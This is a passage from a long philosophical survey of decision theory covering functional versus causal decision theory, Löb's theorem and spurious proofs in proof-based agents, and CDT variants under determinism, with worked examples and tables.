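In Schwarz's own counterexample, which has no predictor, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well have had none, and the man would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

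Suppose, with numbers added here for illustration, that not existing is worth 0 to him, a miserable life 80 and a happy childless life 100. Suppose also that he would certainly exist if the procedure's output were "have children", but would fail to exist with probability *r* if its output were "don't have children". FDT values having children at 80 and not having them at 100(1 − *r*), so it recommends having children if *r* is above 0.2. But he does exist, so by following this advice he gets 80 when he could have had 100.

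A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story is incoherent if every ancestor used FDT and always made the same choice. Each ancestor exists only because the previous one had children, but the first had no such father and so would have had no reason to accept a miserable life. Schwarz replied that he meant a case in which the father's choice is only probably the same, so there is no contradiction. The example also requires only the father to use FDT, and earlier ancestors could have used any theory.

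Procreation has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with existence in place of the million, but it is harder to defend FDT by its results here. A two-boxer who finds an empty box still exists and is poorer than a one-boxer. In Procreation, the people who would do badly by refusing to have children never exist, and everyone who faces the choice is better off refusing. Defenders of FDT can count people who never exist as having lost something, or accept that in this case their theory makes its followers' lives worse. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

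### An evolutionary simulation

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the question of results with an evolutionary computer simulation. In each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, removed 1%, favouring low earners, and changed 0.1% to a randomly chosen type.

In the transparent-box game, 3,000 agents, half CDT and half FDT, each faced a predictor with 99% accuracy. The large prize was 10,000 and the small one 1,000. An FDT agent could expect 9,910 a round (0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000), and a CDT agent 1,100 (0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000). FDT took over so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same even when it started with only CDT agents.

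Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, with the accuracy always above a half. FDT quickly came to dominate in three of the six runs. The least accurate predictor in those three was right 68.9% of the time. FDT has an advantage only if the small prize is less than 2 − 1/*a* times the large one, where *a* is the accuracy. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, the limit is two-thirds. When the condition isn't met, FDT also takes both boxes and the two types earn the same.

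The second game was a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents, divided equally between FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors, which represented CDT agents. Each player got 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator 1. Before each game, the players received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated that the opponent also used FDT. In the first generation they could expect 6.8 a game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they went on to dominate. When the signals were at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents.

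In the last game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This result is weaker evidence because Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average. Topper concedes that this makes their behaviour "rather shallow".

The simulation confirms that one-boxers and selective cooperators do well when others can tell how they will act, but it does not test the reasoning behind their choices. An agent with no decision theory, built to take one box whenever it saw the million, would have earned exactly as much as the FDT agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that simply cooperated with anyone who seemed to be its own type would have done as well. Schwarz already accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He thinks it is better to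 test a decision theory by how well it handles a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and he expects CDT to do better on that test.

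## How can an agent reason about its own procedure giving a different output?

An FDT agent that will take one box has to imagine its procedure outputting "take both boxes" for the same input. But a function has only one output for each input, so that different output is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause could not be true a counterpossible. A CDT agent doesn't need counterpossibles, because it only imagines a person moving differently, which involves no logical contradiction. A forum post, *Controlling Constant Programs*, describes the difficulty as how an agent can control the output of a program whose code already determines it.

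### What follows from an impossible supposition?

Schwarz points out that mathematicians do suppose impossible things, usually to refute them. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In such arguments they accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever B follows mathematically from A, however absurd B is. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact outputs one-boxing, it is a mathematical falsehood that it outputs two-boxing. By this standard, if FDT output two-boxing, the box would be empty and would also contain the million, so the agent cannot compare the two acts.

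Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would remain coherent. Someone who supposes that a function gives a different output is presumably still certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the function does not give that output. Being certain of some claims but not of what they entail breaks the rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT can use a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected value maximization from simpler conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent credences.

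His remaining worry is what else to hold fixed. Most suppositions concern a particular event, but a supposition about FDT's output covers every time and place at which the function runs. An agent that supposes FDT gives a different output in one problem may not be able to assume that its outputs in other problems stay the same. If it can't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

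Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They also say that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's own output were different.

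Comparing the agent to a mathematician reasoning about an unproved conjecture is a fair answer to the worry about coherence. Strictly coherent credences give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so anyone unsure of an unproved theorem already has incoherent credences. The comparison works best for an agent that has not yet worked out its output. Mathematicians have little reason to ask what would be true if a proved conjecture were false, but an agent that is sure it will one-box must still be able to compare this with two-boxing.

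Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor forecast the output of the agent's actual function. For the forecast to match, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who models its actual function gets the other function's output, which brings back the impossible supposition.

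This reply is too hasty when the predictor has examined this particular agent, because updateless CDT can then recommend one-boxing without supposing anything impossible. The impossible supposition is needed in cases like the identical programs, where updateless CDT defects.

### Finding dependencies by proof

Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph of what depends on its output, so they don't have to define what it means to suppose that the output is different. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses this approach and another, in which the agent finds the dependencies by searching for proofs. A forum post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, set out an early version of the proof approach, building on ideas from Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky.

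In this approach, the world is a deterministic program U that returns a payoff. At one or more points, U runs the agent's program, A. The agent has the source code of both, and it chooses in two steps:

1. For each act *a*, search for a proof of "if A outputs *a*, then U returns *u*", for some payoff *u*.
2. Do the act with the highest proved payoff.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

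Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a program of this kind. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Dai's 2009 proposal.) The predictor runs A and fills the opaque box if the output is one-boxing. U then runs A again to find out what the agent does, and pays accordingly. Both runs must give the same output, so two conditionals follow from the code of U:

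- If A outputs one-boxing, U returns 1,000,000.
- If A outputs two-boxing, U returns 1,000.

An agent that acts on these proofs takes one box. It can find them without knowing its own output or assuming that its act causes the prediction. The same reasoning leads it to cooperate with an identical program in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose instead that U contains a fixed line recording that the agent has the lesion, and uses this line, without running A, to compute whether the agent gets cancer. The harm from cancer is then the same in both conditionals, and smoking adds $1,000, so the agent smokes. Proof search can therefore distinguish a predictor from a lesion in principle, but only for an agent that has the source code of its world.

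### The $5 and $10 problem

An "if" in formal logic is weaker than the "if" people use when they make choices. A logical conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. When A does not output one-boxing, the statement "if A outputs one-boxing, U returns 0" is true, and it remains true with any other payoff in place of 0.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Its payoff is the amount it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the agent takes the $5, the payoff is *x*, and if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is *y*". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough will always take the $5, even though it seems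 unlikely that such a proof exists.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system of this kind can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. With □P standing for "P is provable", this is:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

Now let P be the sentence "if A takes the $5, the payoff is $5, and if A takes the $10, the payoff is $0". The argument has six steps:

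1. Suppose P is provable. A will then find a proof in which the $5 has the higher payoff, so it will take the $5.
2. The payoff will be $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A will not take the $10, so the second half of P is also true, because its "if" clause is false.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the code of A and U, so the formal system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
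6. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

Everything A has proved is true, but "If A takes the $10, the payoff is $0" is true only because A doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and point out that further thought will not correct the mistake. (If the search has a time limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.) An agent in Newcomb's problem could likewise prove that if it one-boxes, it gets nothing, and then take both boxes, which makes the conditional true.

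*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside, checks that they are valid, and does whatever act they show to be best. Someone who supplies only spurious proofs can therefore make the agent choose badly without deceiving it. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this problem. As *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* explains, the supplier only has to ignore the natural proofs and look for a spurious one. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, because the agent would act on it and so make its conclusion true.

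### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Slepnev's agent A includes a rule that Nesov proposed. Before looking at payoffs, A checks whether the formal system can prove that A will not do some act. If it can, A does that act immediately. Programmers of such agents call this "playing chicken with the universe".

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the system could prove that U returns 42 if A one-boxes. It can also prove that U returns 1,000,000 if A one-boxes. U can't return both, so the system could prove that A does not one-box. But the new rule would then make A one-box, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, this can't happen, so each act has exactly one provable payoff and A one-boxes. By the same argument, an agent with this rule takes the $10.

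To follow the rule, A must be able to tell that no proof exists, not just fail to find one. Slepnev gives A a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop, and therefore whether a search for a proof would succeed. No real computer can do this. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, also objects that the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. He is unsure whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

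The argument for one-boxing also assumes that the predictor runs A itself. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* considers agents that can work out the prediction. In its models, the agent's formal system proves that one-boxing pays $0 and does not prove that it pays $1,000,000. The post says two-boxing may be right here, since the agent's system does not prove that the predictor's own formal system is consistent, but still calls the result worrying.

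### Does the order of the search matter?

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they made the mistake easier by writing an agent that takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 otherwise. An agent that tried the shortest proofs first, and accepted any proof about either act, would take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when U becomes more complicated. If U computed the same payoffs in a more roundabout way, the spurious proof could be the shortest.

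A reader of Slepnev's post suggested ignoring any conditional whose shortest proof works by proving its "if" clause false. Someone replied that a malicious change to the formal system could defeat this test by making some proofs longer than others.

Benson-Tilsen studied agents that know their own search order. For each act, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a set order and records the first one it can prove. If the proof system can prove that the agent will not do the act, then every payoff is provable for that act, so the agent records the first one in the order. Otherwise it records the true payoff.

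Suppose the agent first tries to prove that taking the $5 bill yields $5 and that taking the $10 bill yields $0. If the system could prove that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill, and so wouldn't take the $10. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

Now suppose that the agent tries $10 first for both bills and takes the $10 bill in a tie. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it record $10 for that bill and take it. The system can't prove this if it proves only truths, so the agent takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for these agents, starting every list with the highest possible payoff is the only order that guarantees the best act whatever the true payoffs are. (The list can also start with a symbol that counts as higher than any payoff.)

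This has much the same effect as Nesov's rule, since the agent would favor any act it had proved it would not do. The result applies only to agents that have a halting oracle and know their own search order, in worlds where the payoff of each act is provable. But those agents cannot avoid playing chicken by choosing a safe search order.

### Credences in place of proofs

An agent that cannot settle every mathematical question might assign credences to unproved claims, including claims about its own output. If its credence that its procedure outputs one-boxing is 0.6, it can condition on either output. In Slepnev's program, its credence that the box contains the million is then 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such an evidential version of functional decision theory, but say that no formal definition of conditional probability works for false logical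 sentences.

The difficulty returns when the agent knows its own output. If its credence in taking the $10 is 0, calculating a credence conditional on taking it would require dividing 0 by 0. Benson-Tilsen considers the obvious counterpart of Nesov's rule, under which the agent immediately takes any act that has probability 0. He says this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitesimal in a framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues developed for such credences.

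Adding some doubt doesn't guarantee sensible expectations either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the $5 and $10 problem can still find a spurious proof about what happens if it does. If the agent's only doubt is whether its hardware will fail, it will expect to take the other act only when something has gone wrong, as in the cosmic ray problem.

In Newcomb's problem, the result also depends on which parts of the world share the randomness. Suppose that A would take both boxes, but that a fair coin toss has a 1% chance of replacing its output. The coin could replace the output separately in the predictor's run and the agent's own run, or the two runs could share the same replacement:

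| | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate randomness in each run | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Shared randomness | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If the two runs use separate randomness, the predictor's run has a 0.5% chance of outputting one-boxing whatever the agent's own run outputs. The agent's act is then no evidence about the prediction, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more, as usual. If the runs share randomness, they always match. A reply to Slepnev's post makes a similar point, that random choices work as intended only if the copies' randomness is correlated, which isn't very realistic in problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

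An agent could also learn the results of its actions by occasionally choosing one at random, a method called epsilon-exploration. If it chose between the bills repeatedly, it would soon learn that taking the $10 bill gets it $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Acting at random can have different results from acting predictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think it worth punishing. An applicant who stole routinely would not get the job. Similarly, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem cannot foresee random choices, a habitual one-boxer who randomly takes both boxes will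 usually get the $1,000,000 and the extra $1,000. The agent would learn from such trials that two-boxing pays more, much as a researcher would by assigning acts at random.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem for agents that can form sentences about their own beliefs and that meet three conditions: the agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and believes everything its logic can prove. Many standard logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Combined with Löb's theorem, this would mean that the agent knows every sentence, including contradictions. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem. But provability in Peano arithmetic satisfies the three conditions, so an agent like A would benefit from these logics only if it acted on some weaker kind of belief.

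*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents would keep their own properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for earlier agents that had to prove their acts met some standard. Stuart Armstrong had noted that agents that reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle, and the paper sketches basic positive results for agents that maximize expected value, including several versions of updateless decision theory. These results bear on Benson-Tilsen's doubt about whether an agent would keep its decision rule, but an agent could keep its rule and still have absurd expectations about the acts it rejects.

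### Putting another program in the agent's place

The $5 and $10 problem is easy from outside the agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that we treat the world as a function of the agent and try different agents in it. An agent that takes the $10 gets $10, and supposing this involves nothing impossible, because different programs can have different outputs. Benson-Tilsen notes that A could do the same by proving what U would pay if another program took A's place. This would give the right values in any world where the payoff depends only on the act.

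But this method requires deciding which parts of the world count as the agent. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem runs the agent's program, A, twice, once to predict the choice and once to pick up the boxes. If the new program replaces both runs, one-boxing pays more. If it replaces only the run that picks up the boxes, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. One-boxers and two-boxers could therefore both accept the method and still disagree about what to replace. The agent is also harder to find in a predictor that models it with different code. A commenter on Slepnev's post argues that if we could find every instance of the agent in the world, we would already have solved the problem.

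Proof search was meant to find those instances by deduction. Slepnev's agent would still take one box if someone rewrote U so that the two runs of A were hard to recognize, as long as the formal system could prove the new program equivalent to the old one. But to recognize copies of itself this way, the agent has to reason about what follows from its own output, which is how spurious proofs arise.

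## Does it matter whether the past and the laws of nature fix the act?

If the laws of nature are deterministic, some of the acts that CDT asks an agent to imagine may be impossible, though not mathematically impossible. The state of the universe at one time, together with the laws, would determine everything that happens afterwards, including what each person does. An agent who believes this knows that the past and the laws rule out all but one of her acts, but she doesn't know which one remains. CDT normally ignores this constraint, and Ahmed designed two bets in which ignoring it looks like a mistake.

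### A bet on the past

Ahmed presented the first bet in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. In Kment's version, an agent either raises her arm or doesn't, and both acts are bets on the same proposition:

P: Yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together necessitate that she does not raise her arm.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | $10 | −$1 |
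| Doesn't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

The agent is certain that determinism is true and that she cannot influence the past or the laws. If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1. If she doesn't, P is true and she wins $1. The other two combinations of act and P never happen, so EDT recommends against raising her arm.

CDT recommends raising it. P is about yesterday and the laws, so her credence in it, *p*, is the same whichever act she supposes:

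- Raising: 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1
- Not raising: *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Raising is $9 better for every value of *p* because of the non-backtracking conditional. Suppose she doesn't raise her arm, so that P is true. On Lewis's account, the nearest world where she raises it has the same past as ours until shortly before the act. A small violation of our laws, which Lewis called a miracle, then lets the arm go up. P concerns our laws, so it is still true in that world, and she wins $10. CDT counts the $10 in favour of raising her arm, though she is certain she will never collect it.

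The table resembles the one for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but this case has no predictor. Given determinism, P is by definition true exactly when she doesn't raise her arm, so the link between P and her act is logical and doesn't depend on a record of accurate predictions. Knowing her own desires can't screen off this link, since nothing she could learn about them would make P compatible with a raised arm. Ahmed concluded that CDT "stands refuted".

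One response is to hold, as some philosophers do, that if the agent had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. CDT then recommends the right choice in this bet. But Kment rewrites the bet so that it refers to yesterday's state as it actually was, together with whatever the laws are. That proposition stays true when the agent imagines a different past under the same laws, and CDT again recommends raising the arm.

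### A bet on the laws

In the second bet, a scientist is very confident of a deterministic theory L. She must endorse it or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true. She should obviously endorse it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, set out Ahmed's argument that CDT permits her to deny it. There are two ways in which endorsing L could be a way of speaking truly:

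- She endorses L, and L is true. If she had denied it, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have occurred. L would then have been false, and her denial true.
- She denies L, but would have spoken truly by endorsing it. The nearest world where she endorses L then obeys L and shares our past. If our world obeyed L as well, she would have endorsed it here too. So L is false here, and her denial is true.

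Whenever she would speak truly by endorsing L, she would also speak truly by denying it. CDT therefore ranks denying L at least as high as endorsing it, however confident she is that L is true.

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, traces such cases to the standard theory of counterfactuals. Under deterministic laws, that theory implies that if the agent had chosen differently, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different. Williamson and Sandgren also trace the problem to counterfactuals and offer two repairs. The first allows impossible worlds, so that the nearest world where she acts differently has the same past and laws as ours. The second takes the bet to be about whether the *actual* world obeys L, which doesn't vary with the act she imagines. Either way, if her credence in L is 0.95, endorsing it is worth 0.95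 and denying it 0.05. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also develops an account on which choosing differently would have changed neither the laws nor the initial conditions.

These versions of CDT respect the laws by holding more facts fixed, without giving weight to any non-causal dependence. Under the first repair, a CDT agent must imagine something impossible, as an FDT agent does. But Kment points out that holding both the past and the laws fixed doesn't help with the bet on the past. If P is true, it remains true when the agent imagines raising her arm, so she still imagines winning $10.

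### Kment's weighted theory

Kment calls a fact unaffected if the agent's decision is not among its causes. Without backward causation, the past and the laws are unaffected. CDT holds such facts fixed where possible, but when they rule out an act, it evaluates the act at a world where some of them are different. Kment considers this wishful thinking. His theory evaluates each act only on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts. In the bet on the past, raising the arm is compatible with them only if P is false, so raising it is worth −$1. Not raising it is compatible with them only if P is true, so not raising it is worth $1.

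A mixture of EDT and CDT follows from this rule. Suppose an agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine her act. The only act compatible with them is then the one she will perform, so assuming that an act is possible amounts to assuming that she does it, as EDT does. If she is certain that they don't determine her act, every act is possible. The assumption then adds nothing, and she follows CDT. In between, the value of an act A is a weighted average:

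U(A) = *w* × (EDT value of A) + (1 − *w*) × (CDT value of A)

She calculates the EDT value assuming that the unaffected facts determine her act, and the CDT value assuming that they don't. The weight *w* is her credence that these facts determine her act, given that A is compatible with them. It can therefore differ between acts.

Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate given either act. The agent has credence 0.5 that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both whether or not they do. When she evaluates one-boxing, she drops the possibility that they determine her to two-box, which has credence 0.25. That leaves 0.25 for being determined to one-box and 0.5 for not being determined, so *w* is 0.25/0.75, or a third, and it is the same for two-boxing. If her choice is not determined, her credence in the million is 0.5.

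| | EDT value, weight 1/3 | CDT value, weight 2/3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $500,000 | about $663,300 |
| Two-boxing | $11,000 | $501,000 | about $337,700 |

Unlike CDT, Kment's theory recommends one-boxing to anyone certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. It recommends two-boxing to anyone certain that those facts don't determine it. For anyone unsure, the recommendation depends on the prizes and on her credence that her choice is determined. In the example, which uses the standard prizes, the theory recommends one-boxing once that credence exceeds about 0.2%. Few people could rule out determinism that firmly, so in practice the theory will usually recommend one-boxing.

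The theory also counts correlations other than the one between a choice and a prediction of it. If an agent is certain that her choice is determined, the theory counts every correlation that EDT counts, including the one between smoking and the lesion. She would then need the tickle defence to justify smoking, just as an evidentialist does. The theory counts these correlations because of her belief about determinism, regardless of whether they come from a predictor, a gene or the meaning of a proposition.

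Kment has to reject the dominance argument for two-boxing, and he restricts the dominance principle to cases where assuming that a given act is possible doesn't change the probability of any state. He also answers the objection that the values his theory assigns to the acts can jump suddenly. Suppose an agent with credence 0.5 in the million is certain that the unaffected facts give one of the acts a 99.99% chance without fixing it. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that those facts fix her act, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that her credence in the million, given that an act is possible, jumps just as abruptly, from 0.5 to 0.99 for one-boxing and from 0.5 to 0.01 for two-boxing. This explains the jump, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the other act shouldn't make so much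 difference.

The theory can also recommend denying a law that the agent believes. Kment imagines a random process with three possible results:

| Credence | Is L true? | What the past and the laws allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | Only denying L |
| 0.1 | Yes | Only asserting L |
| 0.3 | No | Either act |

The agent is 70% confident of L, and Kment stipulates that neither act is evidence about it. Under EDT, she should therefore assert L. But she can assert L only in the last two rows, where it has a probability of 0.1/0.4, or a quarter. She can deny L only in the first and third rows, where it is false with a probability of 0.3/0.9, or a third. Under Kment's theory, she should therefore deny L. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it is an odd result for a theory meant to let people bet sensibly on the laws.

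### Ignoring outcomes that would break a law

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) makes a smaller change to CDT. In its example, Simone can bet on a proposition H about the past, and she is 99% confident that H is true. The bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and costs her $10 if it is false. She also knows that H and the laws together determine that she will not bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or $9,899.90, even though she could win the car only if something broke the laws.

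Sandgren and Williamson accept that Simone would win the car if she bet and H were true. They deny that this gives her a reason to bet. Their Selective CDT has three steps:

1. For each act, set aside any state in which the agent knows that doing the act would break a law.
2. Rescale her credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the act's value as CDT does, with the new credences.

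Step 1 removes the car, so betting is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. In the bet on the past, Step 1 removes the $10 and the −$10, and the agent keeps her arm down.

Selective CDT still recommends two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because a fallible predictor can be wrong without breaking a law. This holds even if the agent believes in determinism, since she may know that some of the four outcomes would break the laws but not which ones, so she rules none out. Kment's theory, by contrast, recommends one-boxing whenever she is certain of determinism. If she knew that a mistaken prediction would itself break a law, the only outcomes left would be $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and Selective CDT would recommend one-boxing too. Selective CDT therefore recognizes a dependence between act and state when the agent knows that the laws exclude a particular combination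 of them, but not when the two are merely correlated.

Kment objects that this rule misses some losing bets. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. The agent is again certain of determinism and has no influence on the coin. She wins $1 in these cases:

- She raises her arm, and either P is true or the coin landed heads.
- She doesn't raise it, P is true and the coin landed tails.

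Raising her arm makes it certain that P is false, so she wins only if the coin lands heads, which has a 40% chance. Not raising it makes P certain, so she wins if the coin lands tails, which has a 60% chance. But the coin could have landed either way, so the laws of nature allow her to win or lose whichever act she chooses. As Kment reads Selective CDT, it therefore removes neither outcome and implies, like CDT, that she should raise her arm. He takes the case to show that the theory has to remove the impossible ways of winning even when a possible one remains.

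### Is there still a choice to make?

James Joyce defends CDT's original advice. In the version of the bet on the past he discusses, the agent is confident of a deterministic theory but not certain of it. As Kment and Fusco report his argument, if the theory is true, only one act is possible for her and she has no real choice, so she should deliberate as if it were false. If it is false, P does not settle what she does, raising her arm can win $10, and dominance applies. On this view, the logical link between P and her act should never affect her decision, because it holds only if she has no real choice.

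Kment doubts that determinism would make the choice unreal, since the past and the laws might determine an act by determining that the agent decides on it. He also gives a case in which Joyce's reasoning looks reckless:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

An agent who considers only the right-hand column will bet against determinism to gain $1, even if she is almost sure that determinism is true. Joyce could reply that she loses nothing by ignoring the left-hand column if she has no choice there. But if she follows this advice, she is nearly certain that she will lose a million dollars, and it is hard to accept that good reasoning would lead to that.

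### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

Adam Elga's paper "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist" turns the two kinds of bet into a proof. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates it and defends CDT. An agent is confident of a deterministic theory D. H says that the initial conditions of the universe are ones that, under D, lead her to raise her hand. She might face either of two problems, here with illustrative sums:

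| | First problem: D true | First problem: D false | Second problem: H true | Second problem: H false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | $100 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keeps it down | $0 | $100 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The first problem is a bet on D, and she should raise her hand. The second is a Newcomb problem with H in place of the prediction, so a causal decision theorist will want her to keep it down. Elga shows that no single set of credences can support both choices, whatever the method of supposing an act, provided that it gives no credence to impossible combinations:

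1. Supposing that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is. H is therefore at least as probable as D.
2. Supposing that she keeps it down, H can be true only if D is false. H is therefore no more probable than the falsity of D.
3. To raise her hand in the first problem, she must think D more probable, supposing that she raises it, than the falsity of D, supposing that she keeps it down.
4. H is therefore more probable supposing that she raises her hand than supposing that she keeps it down. If the sure sum is small enough, she should raise it in the second problem too.

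If D has a probability of 0.9 on either supposition, H has a probability of at least 0.9 on the first and at most 0.1 on the second. That difference is worth at least $800,000, far more than the sure $1,000. Kment can accept this result because his theory lets an agent who is confident of D take one box, but someone who always two-boxes cannot accept it.

Fusco replies that the agent need not have the same credences when she acts in the two problems. Learning what the prizes are can change how likely she thinks each act is, and this changes her credences about the past. In one of Fusco's examples, a woman lives in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw the woman staying, and $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw her going. At first the woman is 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor foresaw this. According to CDT, staying is worth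 $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, she becomes more confident that she will stay, and stays.

In another problem, a second predictor put $20 in the woman's bank account if the predictor foresaw that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is $5 better whatever the woman believes, so she goes, increasingly sure that the $20 is missing. She began both problems with the same credences and rationally ended with different ones. Fusco's own version of CDT is more permissive than Skyrms's and would also allow her to take the bus in the first problem, because going looks better than staying once she is nearly sure she will go.

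Fusco thinks that Elga's agent can do the same. In the first problem she becomes confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. In the second she becomes confident that she will keep it down, and therefore that H is false. The proof doesn't apply because it compares choices made with the same credences.

But the agent still has to suppose doing the act she is about to reject, and the reply doesn't fully explain how. If she is about to raise her hand in the first problem and holds the past fixed when she supposes otherwise, D would have been false if she had kept her hand down, so she would have won by betting against it. That makes keeping it down look better. If she is about to keep her hand down in the second problem and holds the laws fixed when she supposes otherwise, H would have been true if she had raised it, so she would have received the million. To get both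 of the verdicts Fusco wants, she must hold the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that the agent can decide what to do without settling this. She can in the Hoboken examples, because a predictor might have been wrong without any law being broken, but she can't in Elga's problems, because which act looks better depends on what she holds fixed.

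Someone might instead insist that the agent face both problems at once, so that whether she raises her hand decides both. Fusco points out that this adds the prizes together and makes a new problem. Keeping her hand down dominates only if the sure $1,000 is larger than the prize for the bet on D. If that prize is $2,000, two-boxers aren't committed to keeping her hand down.

Like other versions of CDT, Fusco's lets a correlation between act and prediction affect the agent's beliefs but not count as a reason for either act. It rules out combinations that conflict with D, but doesn't determine which of the conflicting facts to drop.

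### Knowing the outcome in advance

A reliable report from the future also seems to fix an outcome before the agent acts. Gallow calls knowledge about the future "foreknowledge" when future events have caused it, and imagines an oracle who supplies it. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether such a report should rule out outcomes as a law of nature does. Gallow does not use the report to rule out outcomes in this way when he argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT.

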